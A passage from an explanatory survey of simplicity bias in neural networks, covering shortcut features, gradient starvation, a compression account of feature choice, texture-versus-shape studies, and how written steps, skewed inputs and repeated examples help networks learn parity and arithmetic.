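Biderman and colleagues question whether simplicity explains these orders. Networks might instead learn whichever patterns occur most often, and simple patterns might just be more common in nature or in the data that people collect.

The evidence from language models can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that a network learns word pairs before triples. No triple can be more common than the pairs inside it, since every occurrence of "one of the" contains an occurrence of "of the".

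Some of the controlled experiments are harder to explain by how often patterns occur. In Rahaman's experiment, all ten waves were present throughout the data, and making the fast ones larger didn't make the network learn them earlier. FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY each determine the label of every string, yet small transformers learn FIRST and MAJORITY easily and usually fail at PARITY.

The objection is testable only if what counts as one pattern is specified in advance. A defender could count each setting of the bits a feature depends on as a separate pattern. In random strings, the first bit is 1 half the time, while any particular setting of three bits occurs only one time in eight. A parity of three bits would then be hard to learn because it consists of several rare patterns. But those patterns are rare because they involve more bits, so rarity would just be another measure of simplicity.

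The most direct test would vary how often a rule applies independently of how simple it is. Suppose a marker in each example shows whether the label is a single bit or the parity of three others. The single-bit rule applies to 90% of the examples in one dataset and 10% in another. If only frequency matters, the network should learn the two rules in opposite orders on the two datasets. If simplicity also matters, the network should still learn the single-bit rule first in some datasets where it is the rarer rule, and the share of examples at which it learns both rules at the same time would show how much simplicity matters. In text, one could compare a pair and a triple of tokens that occur equally often.

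Varying the amount of data is another test, because adding examples leaves the relative frequencies unchanged. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that a learner will switch to a more complex feature once that feature shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of its own description, much as a Bayesian learner switches to a complex solution when it has enough data. On partly synthetic data, their networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor as the dataset grew. Relative frequency alone can't easily explain this result, although it concerns the size of the dataset and not the order within one training run.

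### People and networks

People also tend to learn simple rules first. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, giving eight possible bees. A rule about one feature, such as "short wings are good", was right more often than chance but not always. Participants saw all eight bees 48 times, with feedback. The researchers trained small two-layer networks on the same classifications.

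Both people and networks were quicker to learn the bees that fitted a simple rule. The functions people were inferred to be using also became more sensitive during learning, as the networks' functions did. Afterwards, the participants classified bees with one feature hidden. Among 20 people who had mastered a task with three possible starting rules, those who had relied more on a particular feature while learning also relied more on it in this test. The first rule people learn may therefore still influence how they classify new cases after they have learned a better one.

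A larger study tested whether the order of the examples matters. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, had 207 people classify eight kinds of bug. Six followed a rule about one feature and two were exceptions. The rule alone has an average sensitivity of 1, and the full function has an average sensitivity of 2. Everyone had 240 trials, of which a quarter showed exceptions, but in three different orders:

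- In the mixed order, the share of exceptions stayed the same throughout.
- In the simple-to-complex order, it rose from zero in the first block of trials to half in the last.
- In the complex-to-simple order, it fell from half to zero.

For each participant, the researchers trained a small network on the same sequence of trials. They then identified the strategy each person and each network used in a final test without feedback.

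| Strategy in the final test | Simple to complex | Mixed | Complex to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Networks: rule and exceptions | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
| People: rule only | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Networks: rule only | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |

In the mixed group, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block. This is below chance, as one would expect if many were already applying the rule to the exceptions. By the third block, 47.6% were using the rule alone and 25.4% were using the rule with its exceptions.

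Some of the difference between the groups may come from recent practice. People in the simple-to-complex group had just seen a block in which half the bugs were exceptions, while the complex-to-simple group had just seen a block with none. But the simple-to-complex group also did better than the mixed group on the bugs that followed the rule, which recent practice with exceptions doesn't explain.

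Rubruck and colleagues propose that learners who settle on a simple rule stop representing the other features, and that gradually adding exceptions helps to restore those representations. In a network, a feature that has little effect on the hidden units also produces little gradient, so it recovers slowly. Consistent with this proposal, a further experiment found that people who had first practised a simpler task benefited more from the simple-to-complex order.

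The networks' results resemble people's partly because the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of noise in the hidden units to match human accuracy. The advantage of the simple-to-complex order on exceptions doesn't depend on that tuning, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

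## When two features both predict the answer, which one does the network use?

Networks usually rely on the easier feature, and sometimes they don't use the harder one at all, even if it predicts the label better. Whether this happens depends on how much more accurate the harder feature is and on how much data the network trains on.

### A digit and a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the second paired a one with a truck. Either half alone was almost enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers they used, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

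They trained four types of image classifier on 50,000 of these pairs. Then they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs hardly changed the networks' outputs, but replacing the digits made them no better than chance, because all four had learned to use the digit alone.

The complexity of a photograph of a truck is hard to measure, so Shah and colleagues also used artificial data with a precise measure of simplicity, the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Their simple feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. Along each complex feature, the classes alternate in bands, and separating five bands takes four cuts. Given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only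 the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, so those weren't too hard to learn.

The preference persisted even when it made the networks less accurate. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of the examples, so it could predict the answer correctly only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature always predicted it correctly. The networks got about 95% of new examples right, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was randomised. They got between 98% and 100% of the training examples right, apparently because they had memorised most of the ones that the simple feature mispredicted instead of learning a rule that worked for all of them.

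### Learned but not used

A network can hold information about a feature without using that information to answer. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) looked for such information in a four-layer perceptron trained on the same pairs of digits and photographs. Yunis split each weight matrix into directions and ranked them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After ordinary training, the two leading directions in the first layer were detectors for the two digits, with little weight on the photograph. Swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the cars and trucks made almost no difference.

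Yunis then trained a new network while blocking the three leading directions in each layer of the old one, and repeated this many times, blocking three more directions each time. At first the new networks learned finer and finer details of the digits. They relied on the photographs only in later rounds, when swapping cars and trucks caused errors in more than 60% of cases. So the same kind of network could learn to use the photographs from the same data, but only after losing access to most of the information in the digits.

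Even the early networks held some information about the photographs. A linear probe on the middle layers of five early networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for five late networks was 69.3%, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so this is weak evidence that the late networks held more information.

It's also unclear whether training put that information there. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that probes could read colour, shape and texture from untrained image classifiers well above chance, because random weights preserve much of the input. A probe shows only that information is present. Showing that training added it requires a comparison with an untrained network, and showing that the network uses it requires changing the feature and checking whether the answers change.

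Training can even remove information about a useful feature. Hermann and Lampinen trained classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both determined the label. After training, probes could read colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some cases, the less readable feature was harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

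### An easy, less reliable feature

Hermann and Lampinen also tested an easy feature against a harder, more reliable one. Each input had 32 bits. The first 16 carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried one that requires an exclusive-or (XOR), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer perceptron on 256 examples.

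When the easy feature was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network gradually switched to it. At 80% reliability, the network already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was still more reliable.

In this experiment, a probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer even when that feature didn't predict the label at all. It could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did hardly better. A network seems to keep easy features in its hidden layers without being trained to, whereas it has to learn to compute a hard one.

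### Varying predictivity and availability separately

XOR differs from a linear feature in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Hermann and colleagues designed datasets in which they could set the predictivity and availability of two features independently. They generate each example as follows:

1. They choose a label, +1 or −1, and draw two numbers, the shortcut value z<sub>s</sub> and the core value z<sub>c</sub>. Each comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the label times a constant μ. With μ = 1.28, the number's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and with μ = 1.04, 85% of the time. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.
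2. They multiply each number by its amplification, α<sub>s</sub> or α<sub>c</sub>, and by a fixed random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. This turns each number into a list of 100.
3. Optionally, they nest a feature by passing its list through one or more random layers of tanh units. More layers make the original number harder to recover.
4. They add the two lists to get the input.

Amplification adds no information, because the best classifier can undo it. With a core predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier gives z<sub>c</sub> about 2.5 times as much weight as z<sub>s</sub>. But if the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, a network's weights must be about 160 times as large along the core direction as along the shortcut direction to match this classifier.

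To measure what a trained network relies on, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 combinations of z<sub>s</sub> and z<sub>c</sub> on an even grid. As long as the network agrees with each feature at least half the time, their formula amounts to

reliance = 2 × (share of answers that match the sign of z<sub>s</sub> − share that match the sign of z<sub>c</sub>).

Reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier. At the settings above, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network that relied equally on both features would have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias therefore means that the network uses the shortcut too much, though it may still rely more on the core feature.

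When the two features were equally predictive, eight-layer ReLU networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. When the more amplified feature had a predictivity of 0.85, the other had 0.9, and the amplification ratio was 64, this bias increased with network depth. Networks also preferred a feature they received directly to an equally amplified one that had first passed through several random layers.

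The bias depends on nonlinearity. Linear networks had little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. This is evidence against the idea that shortcuts come from poor data alone, because a linear classifier trained on the same data learns nearly the right balance between the two features.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one feature. When the two features were equally predictive, ResNet18 relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. With a circle four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. Size may explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which tend to fill more of a photograph than the object does.

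The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the training images, but as the background became more predictive, the networks made far more mistakes on birds with the wrong background than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the birds, covering parts of the background or removing its colour all made the networks rely more on the birds. Because the researchers changed the background directly, these results are better evidence that availability affects which feature a network uses than the observation that networks often use backgrounds.

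### The kernel explanation

In a very wide network, training changes each weight so little that a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes the whole process. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Hermann and colleagues used it to calculate how sensitive a trained two-layer network is to amplifying each feature.

They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both. For a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

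(a<sub>1</sub>²μ<sub>1</sub>² − a<sub>2</sub>²μ<sub>2</sub>²) × (a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>),

where a is a feature's amplification and a larger μ means higher predictivity. A positive result means a bias towards the more amplified feature. If the two are equally predictive, the result is positive for any difference in amplification. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, it becomes positive once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.2 times (1.28 / 1.04) that of the core feature, so a ratio of 64 is far past the threshold.

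The formula can be used to predict the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the proof uses a simplified kernel and assumes that the data vary very little within each class.

The result for linear networks is consistent with the equations of Saxe and colleagues, in which a linear network learns the strongest direction first. A linear network that learns an amplified feature first still learns the other one later, and with enough training it reaches the best linear fit.

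Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the best linear fit can itself favour a shortcut. They study data in which most examples form clusters along a shortcut direction, and only a few lie elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the examples lie around +1 or −1 on one axis, depending on their label, and the other 10% lie around +1 or −1 on a second axis. By their formula, a linear network trained with squared error gives each axis the weight

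share of examples / (variance within the clusters + share of examples).

If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47 and 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09, so the common feature gets about five times as much weight. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, nearly equal. The earlier proof assumes a small variance, which hides this effect.

This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues, because the two papers use different standards. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the data, and the effect it describes comes from unbalanced training examples. Hermann and colleagues subtract how much such a fit relies on a feature, and count as bias only what remains after accounting for the statistics of the data.

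Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in ordinary photographs. The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of labels ranked by how quickly the network learns them. The more a feature's labels overlap with the patterns learned fastest, the more available the feature is. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels were more available than the true labels for a pretrained ResNet18. When the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, its availability increased with the size of the patch.

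That is progress on defining availability for natural images, but the test on photographs is partly circular, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions on test images and computed the kernel from the network itself. In a stronger test, researchers would compute the availability of several features before training and predict which one the network will use.

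### Gradient starvation

Once a network fits the data with one feature, it receives little signal to learn another. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their simplified model, a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them.

The effect follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let m be the network's output times the correct label, +1 or −1, so that m is large when the network is confidently right. The strength of the training signal from that example is

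1 / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

At the start, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. Suppose a network trained on Shah's images has learned the digits, and m has risen to 5. The signal is then 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. Learning the photographs would raise m further, but it would barely reduce the loss, which is already close to zero.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line separated the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now used only the points' horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of them. Longer training, a different optimiser and several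 standard ways to prevent overfitting made no difference.

In *Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks*, feature A starves feature B if increasing A's strength lowers the trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network with two features of unequal strength, provided that the features overlap slightly across the training examples. The overlap is needed because each feature would otherwise have its own examples to learn from.

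If this explanation is right, keeping m small should help the network learn the weaker feature. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, the network learned the curved boundary even for the separated crescents. But Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the solution it would reach with squared error, and in their unbalanced data that solution still gives the shortcut more weight.

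Starvation also can't fully explain Shah's experiment with the noisy simple feature. That feature gave no information about 10% of the examples, so these kept producing a strong signal, and the networks memorised them. To explain this, we have to consider how many examples a complex feature must improve predictions on before it is worth learning.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty and colleagues treat training as a problem of compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then the corrections to its predictions. Leaving out the bits that even a perfect model would need,

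total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. For example, suppose that a model based on a shortcut takes 100 bits and wastes 0.20 bits per example, and that a model based on the core feature takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05.

| Training examples | Cost with the shortcut | Cost with the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,050 |
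| 6,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 20,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 |

The core model uses 900 more bits at the start but saves 0.15 bits per example, so it uses fewer bits in total after 900 / 0.15 = 6,000 examples.

To apply this to real networks, Marty and colleagues use prequential coding to estimate how many bits a model takes. A network predicts each label after training on all the previous ones, and a label takes more bits to encode when the network gave it less probability. Early labels take more bits than later ones because the network hasn't learned the rule yet. Adding up these extra bits, measured above the final level, gives the estimated size of the model, much as in Finzi and colleagues' estimate of epiplexity. Retraining after every label would be too slow, so they retrain only at dataset sizes that grow exponentially. To measure one feature at a time, they shuffle all the others.

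In this approach, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory predicts which of two features a network will use when both are available, based on how quickly it learns each one alone. This measure can't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

In one test of the theory, networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour, red or green, did so 75% of the time. Small perceptrons trained on few examples relied on colour. With more data they switched to shape, near the point where the theory predicted the switch. The networks changed over gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would drop colour all at once.

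In the second version, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour was useless without knowing the group. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each group, and a network had to memorise these patterns to identify the group. Together, the pattern and the colour predicted the label every time.

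The networks relied on the shape of the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but with a lot of data they learned the patterns and relied on those instead. Doing so worked best on the training data but would fail on images with new patterns. Simplicity bias had kept the networks from learning this unreliable feature until they had enough data. The switch can happen only if the core feature, here the digit's shape, is an imperfect predictor, because otherwise switching wouldn't improve the network's predictions.

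Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which the networks switched. This is a strong result, but they used only small perceptrons and simple images because prequential coding requires so many training runs. The theory also assumes that each model uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks can combine several partly reliable features.

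The same reasoning may explain the results of Shah and colleagues. Their noisy feature leaves 10% of the labels to chance, and encoding those labels takes an average of 0.1 bits per example. Suppose a network needs 10,000 examples to learn a complex feature when no other feature predicts the label, and guesses until then. Learning the feature then takes about 10,000 bits, one for each guess. Using it instead of the noisy feature saves 0.1 bits per example, so the savings make up for those bits only after about 100,000 examples. A network can therefore have more than enough data to learn a complex feature when it is the only one available, but too little to use it over a simple one that is right 95% of the time. With the digits and photographs, no amount of data would be enough, because the digit is always right and using the photograph instead saves no bits.

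In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, the easy feature predicts the label 80% of the time and the hard feature 90%, so using the hard feature instead of the easy one saves about 0.25 bits per example. Over 256 examples, that is only 65 bits, so the network's preference for the easy feature may be due as much to the small dataset as to the network itself. According to the theory, the network would prefer the hard feature if it had enough data.

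### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about competing features is that image classifiers rely on texture and people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues popularized it in a 2018 study. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and tested which object people and networks would name. The networks, all convolutional, mostly chose the texture, and people mostly chose the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-examined the study in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

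Burgert and colleagues object that this test favoured texture for networks and shape for people. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it had a much larger area, and the experiments with circles and squares show that a larger area alone can make a network prefer a feature. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose "chair" may not have been using texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of each type of object, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

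They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces in each photograph but kept the edges. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shapes as well. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into 16 categories.

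A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after the coarser shuffling. After the finer shuffling it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shapes, such as the parts of an object, rather than on texture. A ResNet50 with a modern training procedure kept 62% after the finer shuffling, so much of this dependence comes from the training rather than the architecture.

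The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, though. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in the photographs, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have lowered accuracy further, but the filters that removed more texture also damaged the shapes. Still, the network could do without much of the texture, which would be surprising if it classified mainly by texture.

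The two experiments also measure different things. A network might use both texture and local shape in ordinary photographs, but follow the texture when the two conflict. The original result would then be correct about conflicts but wrong about what the network normally depends on. Both tests give the same result on Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs because the networks ignored the photographs completely.

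Neither result shows that texture is generally more available than shape. On Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures, networks relied more on shape than on texture. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

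## What makes a hard feature easier to learn?

Parity is hard for gradient descent because a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance. Several changes to the training help by making partial solutions reduce the loss. Earlier training on other data can also help, because the network may already have learned some of the parts it needs.

### Writing out the steps

Suppose the label is the product of the bits at positions 7, 12, 30 and 41 of a 50-bit string, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The training examples can include the running product as well as the label:

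| Step | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x<sub>7</sub> × x<sub>12</sub> | (−1) × (+1) = −1 |
| 2 | result of step 1 × x<sub>30</sub> | (−1) × (−1) = +1 |
| 3 | result of step 2 × x<sub>41</sub> | (+1) × (−1) = −1 |

Without the steps, the network has to find the right set of four positions among 230,300 possible sets. With them, each step is the product of just two numbers, taken from the 50 bits and the results so far. The three steps have 1,225, 1,275 and 1,326 possible pairs, or 3,826 in total. With 25 relevant positions, the 24 steps have about 45,000 possible pairs, compared with about 130 trillion possible sets of positions without the steps. Because each step has so few candidates, it gives a far stronger gradient signal than the final label.

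In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of half the bits in a string if its training data include intermediate results. The number of examples and updates it needs grows only polynomially with the string's length. They extended the proof to every function that a program can compute in polynomial time, given enough intermediate results in the training data.

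Errors can accumulate along the chain, but only slowly. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, where each rate is measured with the earlier results correct. If each of 24 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 2.4% of the time. They also cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers was over 99% with written steps and about 35% without.

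*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn any sparse parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct results of earlier steps. Before training, the network averages all the numbers it has, and its nonlinear function roughly squares the average. The square contains the product of every pair, and the correct result of a step correlates with exactly one of these products, so the update directs attention to the right two positions. The average of the two bits there is 1 or −1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, and the nonlinear function turns this average into their product. However, the paper fixes that function in advance, so the network only has to learn where to attend, not how to multiply.

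A network can also multiply the bits in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on, as in *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026). Sixteen bits still need 15 multiplications, but only four rounds. Having fewer rounds matters if the network will eventually do the work internally, because one layer can handle a whole round. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can teach a transformer with one layer per round to compute the parity internally. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network, which kept its ability as the researchers removed the written steps, is a practical example of this kind of training.

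These proofs concern parities over unknown positions. For PARITY on all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better bound on how well an idealised learner generalises with written steps than without them.

### How many steps are necessary?

Computing the parity of 500 bits with a running tally takes about 500 chain-of-thought steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of steps for PARITY must grow in proportion to the length of the input for idealised transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position.

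The proof shows that if the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing some of the input bits can determine every token in the chain, including the answer, while leaving most bits free. Such a short chain therefore can't compute PARITY, because changing any free bit changes the answer. AND needs no written steps, and fixing a single bit to 0 settles its answer. The same method gives similar bounds for multiplication, finding the median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

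Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The networks still succeeded when the chain included only every third running parity, but not when it was much sparser. Replacing the steps with dots helped much less than writing out the steps, even when there were more dots than input bits, so extra time to compute isn't enough without the written results.

The theorem doesn't apply to real attention heads, which can average over many positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer design computes PARITY without writing out any steps. The bound is more useful as a guide to what small transformers learn in practice than as a limit on what they can express.

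The main drawback of this remedy is that somebody has to supply the steps. For a sparse parity, the intermediate results reveal which positions matter, which is what the learner was supposed to find.

### Skewed inputs and curricula

Changing the inputs can also reveal the relevant positions, without any extra labels. Suppose each bit is +1 more often than −1, so that its average is m instead of 0. For a parity of k bits, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label (a measure of how much they vary together) is then

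m<sup>k−1</sup> × (1 − m²).

It is still zero for an irrelevant bit, so the network can find the relevant bits one at a time, as it would for MAJORITY.

| Relevant bits | Each bit is +1 in 50% of strings | In 75% | In 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000014 | 0.026 |

As Paren notes, Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities when the inputs are suitably non-uniform. Short parities need only a moderate skew in the inputs, but long ones need a heavy one.

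Most possible strings rarely appear in heavily skewed data, so it makes sense to train a network on skewed inputs first and uniform ones later. A planned order of training examples like this is called a curriculum. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved in 2023 that a curriculum gives an advantage in learning parities when the data mix different kinds of input.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, measured the effect of small skews on learning a parity of 6 unknown positions among 20. They gave each bit the skew it had in a random sample of a given size, then trained on fresh strings with those skews. Learning became much faster only when the sample had fewer than about 32 strings. In a sample of 32, a bit's average is typically about 0.18 away from zero, so its more common value appears in about 59% of strings.

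### Repeating examples

Fresh examples normally help a network to generalise, but small transformers sometimes learn faster from fewer examples repeated many times. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every network processed 600 million examples in total, counting repeats:

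| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

A network that always answers 0 gets about 3% right, so the networks with unlimited data had learned nothing useful. Those with 10 million examples or fewer overfitted. In another task, networks had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Those trained on 25 million repeated examples learned 62 of the first 100 possible divisors, while those with unlimited data learned 27.

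Repeating only part of the data can work even better. When Charton and Kempe used 25 million multiplication examples 18 times each and another 150 million once, accuracy rose to 92%. They chose the repeated examples at random, and choosing them more carefully didn't improve accuracy further. This makes it unlikely that the repeated examples helped because they were especially easy or informative.

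Liu and colleagues found the same advantage when every training step used the whole dataset. The network then uses each example once per step, whatever the dataset's size, so the number of repeats can't explain the advantage. On the parity of 6 positions among 20, a network with 16,384 examples needed about 1,500 steps, while one with all 1,048,576 strings needed more than 2,000. Each step on the smaller dataset also took 1/64 as much computation, so the total fell by a factor of about 100.

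Accidental skew in a small dataset doesn't explain this either. In a sample of 16,384 strings, the average of a bit is typically about 0.008 away from zero. By the formula above, the covariance for six relevant bits is about 0.00000000003. Liu and colleagues also removed this skew from the small datasets, and the networks learned just as fast.

Their explanation concerns the balance between layers. In a two-layer network, the first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start small. For a parity of two positions among n bits, the true signal that makes the second layer's weights grow is about 1/n. In a random sample of N examples, chance patterns add a signal of about 1/√N. With 100 bits and 400 examples, the true signal is about 0.01 and the chance signal about 0.05. The chance patterns are useless for the task, but they enlarge the second layer's weights,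 so the first layer then learns the relevant positions faster.

If this is right, the labels in the early phase shouldn't matter. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks on a small set with random labels before switching to the full set with correct ones. The speedup was about as large as with correct labels throughout. Choosing better initial weight sizes or separate learning rates for each layer greatly reduced the advantage of small datasets and sometimes removed it. For these tasks, repetition seems to partly substitute for careful tuning.

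Using fewer examples is also mainly a way to save time, because more examples generally gave better results once Paren allowed more steps for them. Even then, larger datasets could be slower to fit. On the parity of 11 unknown positions among 22, transformers trained on 24,000 examples got 90% of their training strings right, while those trained on 240,000 got only 77%, despite taking ten times as many steps. But the larger dataset gave better results on new strings, with 70% right compared with 60%. A compromise is to start with a small part of the dataset. With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of steps, the best of three schedules used a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of training and all of them for the rest.

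*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repeating examples during training made transformers learn an in-context task up to twice as fast. It also reports that very frequent repetition led to strategies that worked poorly on new data.

Pretrained language models can benefit from repetition too, though perhaps for another reason. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on long worked solutions and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It got 17% of the answers right when trained with one pass through 51,200 solutions, and 39% when trained with 32 passes through 1,600. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so the comparison wasn't unfair to the larger dataset.

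Much of this gain probably comes from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one pass completed 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that repetition taught the model how to work through a long solution more than it taught mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the cause as an open problem.

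### Changing how the problem is written

When a network adds two numbers, the order in which it writes the digits of the answer affects how much it has to compute at once. For example, 4,821 + 5,178 is 9,999, but 4,821 + 5,179 is 10,000. The last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer, so a network that writes from left to right must take the last digits into account before it writes the first.

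If a network writes the answer to an addition problem from right to left, it can work out each new digit from only five others: the two digits in the current column, the two in the previous column and the digit it has just written. In 4,821 + 5,179, for example, the tens column contains 2 and 7, and its answer digit is 0. Since 2 + 7 is 9, a carry of 1 must have come in to make 10. A 1 therefore carries into the hundreds column, where 8 + 1 + 1 is 10, so the next digit is 0.

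Writing the digits of a sum in reverse, starting with the ones digit, has much the same effect as writing out steps, because the digits already written contain the information the network needs about earlier carries. Reversal doesn't make the output longer, and it helped Zhou and colleagues' transformers with addition. But it only works when the answer can be written in an order where each part depends on little besides the parts before it.

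### When extra supervision hides the real task

Training on every token of an answer usually gives a network more to learn from, but it has the opposite effect in the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. Each graph in this task consists of several arms that share a start node. The network receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between these two nodes.

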